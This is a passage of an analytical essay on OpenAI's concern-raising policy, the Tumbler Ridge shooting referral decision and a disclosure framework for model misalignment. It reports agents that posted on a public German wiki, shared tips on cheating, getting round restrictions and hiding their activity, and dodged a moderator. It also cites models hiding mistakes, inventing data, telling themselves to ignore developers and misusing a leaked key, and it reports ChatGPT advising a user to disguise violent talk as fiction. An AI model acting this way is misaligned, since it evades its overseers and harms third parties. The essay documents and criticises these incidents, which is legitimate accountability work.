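Whatever the reason for them, the dismissals show other employees the limits on what they may disclose. Staff may take a concern to a public authority, but an evaluation organisation is not one, and OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. A company has good reasons to protect its secrets, particularly when its models could help attackers, but this secrecy makes outside evaluators depend on what the company chooses to show them. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach, for instance, received most of their transcripts only after pointing out gaps in the first set. An employee who noticed such a gap would need approval before giving the investigators the missing transcripts.

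### The internal route for a worried employee

In April 2024 OpenAI opened an Integrity Line, which employees can use anonymously at any hour. Later that year it was criticised for making departing staff sign a promise never to disparage the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares. In October it became the first leading AI company to publish its rules for raising concerns.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, replaced those rules. It protects anyone who raises a concern in good faith, meaning they reasonably believe that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety problem needs more attention. The policy has two routes for raising concerns, which work quite differently.

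| Stage | Report of misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A manager, the personnel department, the Compliance or Legal team, or the Integrity Line | Normal discussion with colleagues, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Acknowledgement | Aim of 2 business days | No deadline |
| Review | An investigator gathers documents and interviews people | Compliance consults experts on the subject |
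| News of progress | Within 30 days, barring exceptional circumstances | Compliance says when the review is over, with no deadline |
| Later check for retaliation | Possible 30–45 days after closure, for certain kinds of case | None specified |

The safety route is also narrower than many employees might expect. Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. It may refer the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee, or it may conclude that the right people are already dealing with it, even if the employee thinks they are making a terrible mistake. OpenAI stresses that this is not a formal investigation.

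The reason it gives is sensible. People can disagree about safety in good faith, and an investigator looking for wrongdoing may be the wrong person to settle a technical argument. But separating safety concerns from misconduct leaves a gap. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "track and appropriately investigate" reported breaches of the framework. In the newer policy, it lists non-compliance with the framework as a safety concern, which gets no formal investigation, unless the breach was intentional, in which case it counts as misconduct and does get one. The employee may have no way of knowing whether a breach was intentional until someone investigates.

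Neither route is fast enough for an emergency. Suppose an engineer had objected on 27 June 2026, when on-call staff let the hacking test continue. Even if Compliance had treated the objection as misconduct, OpenAI could have met its deadlines by acknowledging it on 30 June and sending an update on 27 July, after the agents had attacked Hugging Face on 11 July. The engineer would have needed someone who could stop the run immediately.

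The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports employees of AI companies, reviewed the revised policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier version and judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive published by any leading AI company. At the time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published one, while Anthropic had published one on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

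AIWI also finds it unclear whether employees could enforce OpenAI's promise not to retaliate where the law doesn't already protect them, and how independent Compliance is of the executives whose decisions it may have to question. It criticises OpenAI for offering no appeal and no direct route to the board's committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome, and for not committing to report how often employees use the system or what comes of it. AIWI acknowledges that some of these protections may exist in practice, but employees deciding whether to speak up can't rely on them if nobody has described them.

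AIWI advises employees to see an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. It cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people probably tell their employer first, so this figure doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier. Comparing the risks would require knowing how many people used each route and suffered no retaliation.

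An OpenAI employee who no longer trusts the internal reporting process can go to a regulator, Congress or California's attorney general without telling the company first. OpenAI (2026) confirmed this right when it announced the policy, but added that its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets in any other way. Someone who wants to warn the public therefore has to work out, probably with a lawyer's help, how much of the danger they can describe without revealing how the model works.

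## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and the decision to report a user

In June 2025 some OpenAI employees wanted to warn the Canadian police about a ChatGPT user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, but the company's leaders decided against it. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

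Employees raised this concern through the normal channels. As with the testers' doubts about GPT-4o, the warning reached people who could act on it, but they followed a rule under which they were not supposed to act.

### What OpenAI saw in June 2025

Over several days that month, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, and an automated system flagged her messages. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages might point to real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian authorities. The Wall Street Journal reported this account from unnamed sources, and the Hungarian news site 444 relayed it in *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) also reports that leaders overruled the staff who recommended telling the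 authorities.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, confirmed the outline in a letter to Canada's AI minister, writing that human reviewers had considered both whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Its threshold for a referral at the time was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, the law firm that represents many of the victims.

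A threat can be credible without being imminent. The attack came eight months later, so someone who applied the threshold as written could have reached the same decision in good faith. The fault would then lie mainly in the rule. Imminence is a sensible test for sending police immediately, but a poor one for deciding whether anyone should look into a teenager who keeps writing about shooting people.

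The victims' lawyers say the evidence was stronger than OpenAI admits. According to court filings described in *Nạn nhân vụ xả súng ở Canada đệ đơn kiện OpenAI*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, safety staff told executives in internal messages that the account posed a credible and specific threat of gun violence against real people. Jay Edelson, the lead lawyer, says that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, repeatedly rejected requests to alert the authorities. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said it was completely untrue that Lehane was involved in the decision and denied that politics or public relations influenced it. No court has yet tested either account.

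The police already knew Van Rootselaar. According to 444, they had visited her home several times over mental health problems and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI's reviewers could not see this history, but a referral would have let the police consider it alongside her messages, which they had no access to. Because officers had removed guns from the home before, they might have taken a report about gun violence seriously, though they might also have made one more visit and taken no further action.

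After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed it. O'Leary says the company discovered the account only after her name became public. In September 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones reported that on this account ChatGPT had advised her to present violent scenarios as fiction so that the system wouldn't flag her again. If that is accurate, it was a serious technical failure, and better training might have prevented it. Catching the second account would also have given reviewers another chance to make a referral. But neither fix would have taken a gun away from her, and because OpenAI banned her without reporting her, the only people who had seen the danger could no longer follow what she was doing.

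### How a report leaves the company

OpenAI set out its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026. That document and the company's job advertisements together describe fairly fully how a report reaches the authorities.

1. Automated detection: software scans what users write and upload. It includes classifiers, which sort content into categories, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.
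2. Human review: trained staff read the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, act on a breach of the rules or pass the case on.
3. Escalation: investigators assess the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
4. Legal check: child-safety specialists send their reports through legal and operational review. OpenAI doesn't describe an equivalent step for threats of violence, although its safety analysts work closely with its lawyers.
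5. Referral: the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.
6. Record: staff document the evidence and their reasons, and analysts later search past cases for trends and mistakes.

OpenAI decides separately whether to ban a user and whether to report them to law enforcement, and it does not report most users it bans for violence. Banned users can appeal, but OpenAI mentions no way to appeal a referral, and a person under investigation might not know that OpenAI had referred them.

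OpenAI had described a shorter version of this procedure in 2025. According to the summary in Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, a human reviewer could report to the police anyone they judged to pose an imminent threat to others. Neither description identifies who makes the final decision when reviewers and executives disagree, as they did in June 2025.

### The analysts who handle these cases

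For its round-the-clock Global Safety Response team, OpenAI wants analysts with at least five years' experience in areas such as content moderation, fraud or investigations, and offers $189,000 to $210,000 a year plus shares. These analysts check the quality of colleagues' decisions and look for steps to automate, among other duties. The Dublin post described in OpenAI's *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response* includes handling appeals, writing instructions for other teams, and coordinating lawyers, engineers and customer-facing staff in complex cases.

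Child-safety specialists at OpenAI investigate abuse images and grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to exploit them. Their five-day week includes one weekend day. The equivalent job at Anthropic is more managerial. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026), the analyst trains and supervises the partners who review content, prevents backlogs, writes decision trees and settles unfamiliar cases. The analyst also needs some database skills to spot growing queues and detectors that have started to miss things. Both companies warn applicants that they will see disturbing material.

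None of the advertisements lists clinical training as a qualification, which is presumably one reason OpenAI consults mental health experts. Round-the-clock cover matters most when someone threatens to act that night. It would have made little difference in June 2025, when the reviewers had days to discuss the case but lacked authority.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

American companies have no such discretion over child sexual abuse material. Once an online provider knows of apparent abuse material on its service, the law requires it to report this to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that receives such reports through its CyberTipline. An OpenAI specialist who finds abuse images has to establish what the material is, prepare an accurate report and get it through legal review in time, but doesn't have to persuade an executive that a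 child is in imminent danger.

OpenAI makes far more CyberTipline reports than law enforcement referrals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for January to June 2026, or about 700 a day. The company made over 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September, according to a company post covered by Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. If the true figure is close to 200, that is a little over two a day.

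The legal duty explains only part of this gap. Abuse material is usually illegal to possess, so the file itself is the evidence, and software can recognise a known image from its fingerprint. A violent message is often legal to write, and reporting its author means predicting what that person will do, which fingerprint matching cannot do. Even if a law required companies to report every "credible threat", someone would still have to decide which threats were credible.

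### Why a good detector mostly finds harmless people

That decision is difficult because attackers are so rare. The numbers in the following example are invented, but plausible for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 100 are planning a serious attack. A detector flags 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags only one in every 1,000 harmless users. The chance that a flagged user is an attacker is:

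P(attacker | flag) = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the share of users who are attackers (0.0000002), *s* is the share of attackers the detector flags (0.9) and *f* is the share of harmless users it flags (0.001). About 0.018 per cent of flagged users are attackers. The detector flags 90 attackers and about 500,000 harmless people, which is more than 5,000 false alarms for each true one.

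Human reviewers then have to reduce that number. Suppose strict reviewers pass on 80 per cent of the flagged attackers and one in 1,000 of the false alarms, while reviewers with a lower threshold pass on 90 per cent of the attackers and one in 100 of the false alarms.

| Stage (invented numbers) | Attackers | Harmless users | Harmless users per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 499,999,900 | About 5 million |
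| Flagged by the detector | 90 | About 500,000 | About 5,600 |
| Reported under the strict threshold | 72 | About 500 | About 7 |
| Reported under the lower threshold | 81 | About 5,000 | About 62 |

The lower threshold leads to nine more reports about real attackers and about 4,500 more about harmless people, or 500 harmless people for each extra attacker. Whether that is worth it depends on what happens after a report. Many people would accept 500 discreet checks, each ending with an officer closing the file, for a chance to prevent a school shooting, but they would probably not accept 500 armed raids.

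The example probably overstates the share of referrals that are pointless, because it counts only people planning major attacks. Police also want to know about stalking and threats within families, which are much more common. But the example also assumes that reviewers are very accurate, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how accurate its real reviewers are.

The calculation is a strong argument against sending automated flags straight to the police, but a much weaker one against referring Van Rootselaar. By the time her case reached OpenAI's leaders, the detector had flagged her, about a dozen people had considered her messages, and some had recommended reporting her. The relevant base rate at that point was the share of dangerous people among users whom experienced reviewers wanted to report, which must be far higher than one in five million. OpenAI hasn't published that share and may not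 know it, since a company rarely learns what happens to users it bans but doesn't report.

### The case for a lower threshold and the case against

People who want more reports can argue that missing an attack, which may kill many people, is worse than causing an unnecessary and upsetting police visit. The police can also find out things that a company can't, such as whether someone has access to guns, so it makes sense to let them decide how serious a threat is. An imminence test instead requires the company to be nearly sure of the threat before it contacts them. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI employee who now helps run the non-profit Maiden Labs, wants regulation and mandatory reporting, according to Ta Nea's *Οικογένειες θυμάτων μηνύουν την OpenAI για χρήση του ChatGPT από τον δράστη* (2026), a Greek report on the first lawsuits.

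OpenAI's reasons for caution are also serious. It told the Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause a person and their family. People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. Some users who write about violence are writing fiction, some are describing thoughts that frighten them, and some are asking for help not to act on those thoughts. If users expect a chatbot company to pass such conversations to the police, those who want help may stop asking for it. This effect is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can count the conversations people avoid.

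In a Brazilian case, OpenAI gave the FBI information about a 36-year-old farmer who, over two months, had allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Rijo reports that the authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. His lawyer says OpenAI handed over only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

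OpenAI cites this case as evidence that its referrals help to disrupt violent plots. The published facts don't show whether that is right: the referral may well have protected the child, but a man may also have lost nearly two months of freedom over words he would never have acted on. The lawyer's complaint is a good argument for sending investigators complete conversations, because a reply that encouraged violent talk, or treated it as a story, could change how they read the message that follows.

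Much of the disagreement might shrink if companies had options between reporting someone as an emergency and telling nobody. For instance, a company could send a less urgent case to a police unit that works with mental health services, and say that it has seen no sign of an immediate attack. This would still intrude on the user's privacy, and it would be an improvement only where such a unit exists and has the staff to respond sensibly.

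### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, as a police spokesman confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). In her letter of 26 February, O’Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account it had banned in June. The test was still an "imminent and credible risk", but reviewers no longer needed a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to conclude that there was one.

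She also dated the work on these criteria to "several months ago", apparently before the shooting. If so, there was still time to report Van Rootselaar when OpenAI adopted a standard that her case would have met. But OpenAI would have had to apply the standard to past cases, and O'Leary mentions no review of earlier bans. Reviewing every banned account would be a lot of work, although OpenAI could have started with the few that its staff had wanted to report.

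The letter contains four other promises:

- a direct point of contact with the Canadian police;
- better detection of people who return after a ban;
- periodic checks on the thresholds in the automated systems;
- referrals to local sources of help for users in distress.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises further measures that OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking, and less practical information about weapons to teenagers. ChatGPT will also be able to end a conversation in which someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, the company has also told parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. These alerts give OpenAI an option between telling no one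 and contacting the police, but they wouldn't help if the parents are themselves in danger or haven't linked their account.

The new referral policy is hard to judge from the number of referrals alone. OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country and no count of how many referrals led to an arrest or proved groundless. A rise could mean more violence, more users or a lower threshold for referral. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but as Rijo points out, it hasn't committed to publishing any of these figures.

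### How Canada's governments responded

Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa on 24 February. The meeting left ministers disappointed, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless the company changed its approach quickly. After receiving O'Leary's letter, Solomon said he had "not yet seen a detailed plan" for carrying out its promises, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. When Mother Jones published its report in September, the federal government said it raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*). A law of the kind Fraser threatened could set a threshold for reporting users, unlike the laws in some places that require AI companies to report incidents.

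In April Altman apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", as DW reported. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". In September Eby accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026), and the province sued. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the province accuses the company of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, and wants it to pay for a new school.

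### Where the lawsuits stand

Victims' families filed the first seven lawsuits in April, in the federal court in San Francisco. Another 30 followed in September, on behalf of students, teachers and others. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want damages and all of OpenAI's internal documents on its decision not to tell the police. Including suits by the province and the local school district, the total had reached 41 by November.

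OpenAI has asked a California court to dismiss all the lawsuits over the shooting. In September it argued that any case belongs in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). On 18 November it added broader arguments, which Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) describes. OpenAI says the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, covers conversations with chatbots. It also says that the law on defective products doesn't apply to ChatGPT because it is a service, and that the company had no duty to warn the police.

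The argument about duty bears most directly on referrals. Mark Stacey, whose wife was one of the victims, had invoked the duty of California psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, and a therapist knows each patient in a way that no company can know hundreds of millions of users. But OpenAI's staff had read and discussed this user's messages by June 2025, so the comparison is closer for her than for users in general. If the court accepts OpenAI's argument, reporting a dangerous user will remain voluntary under the law at issue, and the company will be free to raise its reporting threshold again.

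OpenAI also points out that none of Van Rootselaar's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that from November 2025 she sent about three messages a day, down from about 30. This is good evidence that OpenAI could not have predicted the attack. It is a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI should have told the police in June that she might be dangerous, because such a warning didn't need to name a school.

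The public may soon see what the reviewers saw. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs sealed, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing instructions for making weapons, and the court set the logs' release for 8 December. She has not ruled on whether OpenAI was negligent. A hearing on moving the cases to British Columbia is due on 17 December.

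## The wiki posts that outside researchers found

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI again had to decide whether to inform outsiders, this time about its own agents. In May and June the agents had taken over a German website and used it to pass messages to each other. OpenAI didn't tell the public until 5 September, the day after researchers published what the agents had written.

The website was DSEWiki, a wiki for German-speaking programmers. Anyone can edit it, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports only about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents seem to have been doing timed exercises in looking up facts online. They left one another answers, links, and tips on cheating, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing.

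### How the researchers found and rebuilt the pages

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, wrote the report with Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. The press calls them the Nightingale Collective. After the Hugging Face breach, they began looking for signs of other agents on the internet. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes their search. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website an agent might manage to write on when it was only supposed to read. Its list included early wikis, and its answer to a follow-up question included the name of the software that DSEWiki appears to use. The researchers found the posts in late August.

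By then a moderator had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. They also published their data so other people could check the findings. Within hours Willison had turned the data into a searchable database.

Agents first wrote on DSEWiki on 24 May, after making test edits elsewhere on 11 May. The moderator noticed on 2 June and began removing what looked like spam. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. On 19 June the agents worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and began making backup copies with names that started with "ZZZ". The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

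### How certain the attribution was

The researchers had no access to OpenAI's records, so they had to infer who was behind the posts. The speed of the edits and the narrow focus on test-like questions pointed to AI agents, but not to any particular company. About half of the agents gave themselves names that suggested a link with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". That is weak evidence, because a hoaxer could choose the same names and AI models are sometimes wrong about their own origins. About 98.5 per cent of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses but that also has many other customers.

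The best evidence of who ran the agents came from visits to the wiki. On 21 June, visitors from addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site the way a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. The visits alone show only that somebody at OpenAI had heard of the wiki, but together with the sudden stop, they make it hard to believe that the agents belonged to anyone else.

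The report appeared on 4 September. In *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters article that broke the story, Seetharaman and Satter also cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter who said the agents were OpenAI's. A company spokesperson complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show OpenAI the report in advance, but also said that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, which came close to admitting that the agents were OpenAI's. These statements made the attribution very probable even before OpenAI confirmed it the next day.

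Volunteers started finding more sites within hours of the report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). OpenAI's confirmation doesn't settle who was responsible for the agents on all of those sites. Fortune (2026) described them only as "seemingly" built by OpenAI.

### Why the counts differ

Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits by agents on DSEWiki, a German wiki. SiliconANGLE reported roughly 17,000 posts there and about 18,000 in total, with the rest on sites such as PublicTestWiki and Uncyclopedia. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) attributes all 18,000 to DSEWiki, apparently by merging the two totals. Press reports also differ on whether the episode lasted six weeks or two months. DSEWiki received posts over 39 days, or 52 if the count starts with the test edits on 11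 May.

None of these figures is a count of agents. More than 3,700 names appeared on the posts, but one agent could have used several names, and several agents could have shared a name.

### What OpenAI knew and why it kept quiet

Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and kept it secret while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The visits on 21 June suggest that at least some employees knew almost 11 weeks before the report, though they may not have been senior. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's statement of 5 September did not say when the company found out.

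On 27 June, six days after the visits, on-call staff in the Hugging Face case let the hacking test continue even though its agents were using a message board. Somebody at OpenAI had apparently just looked at a public website that other agents were using for the same purpose. If the on-call staff had known this, they might have recognised a recurring behaviour rather than an oddity of one test.

Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of agent activity but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI said it was false that its "legal team discouraged investigation of the incident". Willison calls this denial quite narrow, since it leaves open whether anyone outside the legal team did so. Nolan writes that executives pressured employees to keep quiet, which goes further than what Reuters reported.

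OpenAI said it had classified the episode as research. It had usually described misalignment in research publications such as system cards, and the wiki posts looked like behaviour it had already documented in its internal coding agents and in its safety notes on GPT-5.6. OpenAI put the Hugging Face breach through the normal process for security incidents because the breach had compromised the security of two companies. It added that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment that fell short of a security incident.

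Most of the strange behaviour that researchers see in misbehaving models never leaves the laboratory, but this did, and a volunteer moderator spent part of June deleting the results. The agents also tried to tamper with the website. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, called this a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputes. A system card can describe a model's tendency to coordinate with other agents, but a website's owner would not learn from that description that it had happened on their site. OpenAI seemed to accept this distinction when it wrote, in a statement quoted by Gizmodo, that it needed standards for sharing "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models".

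OpenAI had also had a direct opportunity to disclose the episode when two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases. Nolan reports that, according to Ryan, OpenAI refused to answer. The European Commission received a report about the wiki but wouldn't say when it arrived.

Willison finds a deliberate cover-up hard to understand, because the evidence was on public websites. But nobody outside OpenAI recognised it for more than two months, and it might have gone unrecognised for much longer if the researchers had not gone looking.

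### The disclosure framework of September 2026

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out the rules it had promised. Any employee may flag a possible incident. Safety and alignment staff then assess what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company, and decide whether to publish. The reviewers are senior leaders of those teams, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

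The reviewers assign each case to one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes.

| Track | Cases it is meant for | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Those that need little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Those that need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Complex ones, especially if they involve third parties | No fixed date |

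Despite the targets, OpenAI may delay the details of any case because of security concerns, legal obligations or the need to let an affected party fix a flaw first. It can choose whether to publish a short notice before an investigation is complete. Employees who think an incident should be public and are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

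OpenAI released six reports with the framework, all about models in training or evaluation. The reports describe models hiding mistakes, inventing data, writing themselves instructions to ignore their developers, using a leaked access key, uploading files to public websites without asking, and exchanging messages or files through channels they were not supposed to use. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI warned that the six reports were not a complete list and did not show how often such behaviour happens or the full range of its severity.

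Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered the incidents. OpenAI had known about the most recent one for 38 days before publishing it, and about at least three others for 114 days, since 25 May. One of those three appears to be an upload from October 2025 that nobody had noticed for seven months. The new targets could shorten the time between discovery and publication, but not the time it takes to discover an incident.

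The Indian Express notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, had reported similar incidents months after they happened.

### What the framework would have changed

The wiki posts would clearly qualify for disclosure now. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the framework covers unapproved coordination between AI systems, and an incident can qualify without causing harm or being part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could no longer withhold such an episode merely because it was not a security incident.

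It is much less certain whether the public would have heard about it sooner. If an employee had flagged the wiki on Monday 22 June and the time limits had run from that day, OpenAI would have aimed to publish by 30 June for a case ready for disclosure, or by 9 July for one that needed a minor investigation. Both dates come before 11 July, when the agents attacked Hugging Face. A public report might have made OpenAI's staff take agents' message boards more seriously and prompted other companies to check their servers.

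But the wiki belonged to somebody else, and complex cases involving third parties will generally go on the slow track. Thousands of posts by agents across several websites could easily count as complex. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on that track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The exception makes sense when an early announcement would show attackers a weakness that the owner hasn't fixed, but less so for a wiki whose moderator was already deleting the posts. Under these rules, the incidents that matter most to outsiders are the most likely to have no deadline. Requiring a brief notice within 12 days in every case, with the sensitive details left out, would remove much of this problem.

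Compliance is also up to OpenAI. Kai Chen, who leads its alignment research, told Axios that the company was acting voluntarily, since there is no industry-wide framework. OpenAI's staff decide whether a case qualifies, which track it goes on and whether an exception applies. The right to appeal to senior leaders might help an employee whose immediate colleagues are too cautious, but it would do little if the leaders wanted to keep the incident quiet, as Reuters' sources say they did with the wiki. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that lawmakers should extend existing transparency laws to cover such events.

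If OpenAI keeps publishing the date it discovered each incident, outsiders can check whether it met its targets, but not for incidents it decides not to publish. Two months after the framework appeared, most of the incidents counted in California's lawsuit were reportedly still unpublished. Some may still be under investigation, and others may not meet the framework's definition, but the public can't tell.

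The number of cases could also overwhelm the reviewers. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one hacking test in July, so a search of past training and testing could plausibly produce tens of thousands of possible incidents. If there were 20,000 and each took half an hour to review, the work would take 10,000 hours, or about five people working full time for a year. If only one in 100 deserved publication, OpenAI would have 200 reports to write, compared with the six it released in September.

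AI models could do the first round of sorting, though the ones that read transcripts for the Hugging Face investigators missed important details. A company with a backlog might also be tempted to put doubtful cases on the slow track, which has no deadline. OpenAI could make this easier to detect, without revealing technical secrets, by regularly publishing how many cases employees have flagged, how many are on each track and how long the oldest has waited.

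### What outsiders added and what they could not see

The researchers' main contribution was to make the incident public, since OpenAI probably knew about the wiki before they did. OpenAI then acknowledged the incident within a day and published its framework within a fortnight. CNA reports that OpenAI admitted some other incidents only after third parties had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

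Von Arx and her colleagues also worked without OpenAI's permission. They chose their own question and published the evidence in full, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to agree on a scope with the company and rely on it for transcripts. Because Von Arx's team worked independently, however, OpenAI had no chance to correct mistakes before publication.

The outside researchers could read the agents' posts but not their instructions, so accounts of the exercise differ. Ars Technica called it a probable test of hacking ability, while Willison and SiliconANGLE describe it as timed web research. The difference matters because developers expect intrusions in a hacking test and often explain intrusions as part of one. If Willison is right, agents misbehaved in much the same way without being asked to attack anything.

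The researchers also could not see which model was involved, what the agents had written in their private reasoning, or who at OpenAI ended the activity and why. They could find only agents that left public traces on the kinds of site they had thought to search. They would not have found agents that exchanged messages inside a company's network, like those in one of OpenAI's six reports.

For the same reason, nobody outside OpenAI can say for certain how much of the fault was technical. Fried and Sabin report that some security experts think basic controls would have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen partly agreed, blaming both insufficient controls and models that had improved faster than OpenAI expected. A reliable block on writing to outside websites would have stopped the agents from posting on DSEWiki, but it wouldn't have removed their inclination to cooperate on tests they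 were supposed to take separately. Willison suggests that training may have taught the agents which wiki to use, since successful habits carry over to later versions of a model. Only OpenAI has the training records that could confirm this.

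## Aviation's confidential reports and the public AI incident databases

Outside researchers found the wiki posts about two months after somebody at OpenAI had apparently looked at them. In 1974 a far more important warning stayed inside an American airline. A United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for telling other airlines' pilots. Six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in a storm and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

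The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which lets aviation workers report hazards and mistakes in confidence. Public databases of AI incidents are also meant to help an industry learn from its failures, but they get most of their information from the news. Both depend on analysts outside the companies to interpret the information.

### Why the regulator stepped aside

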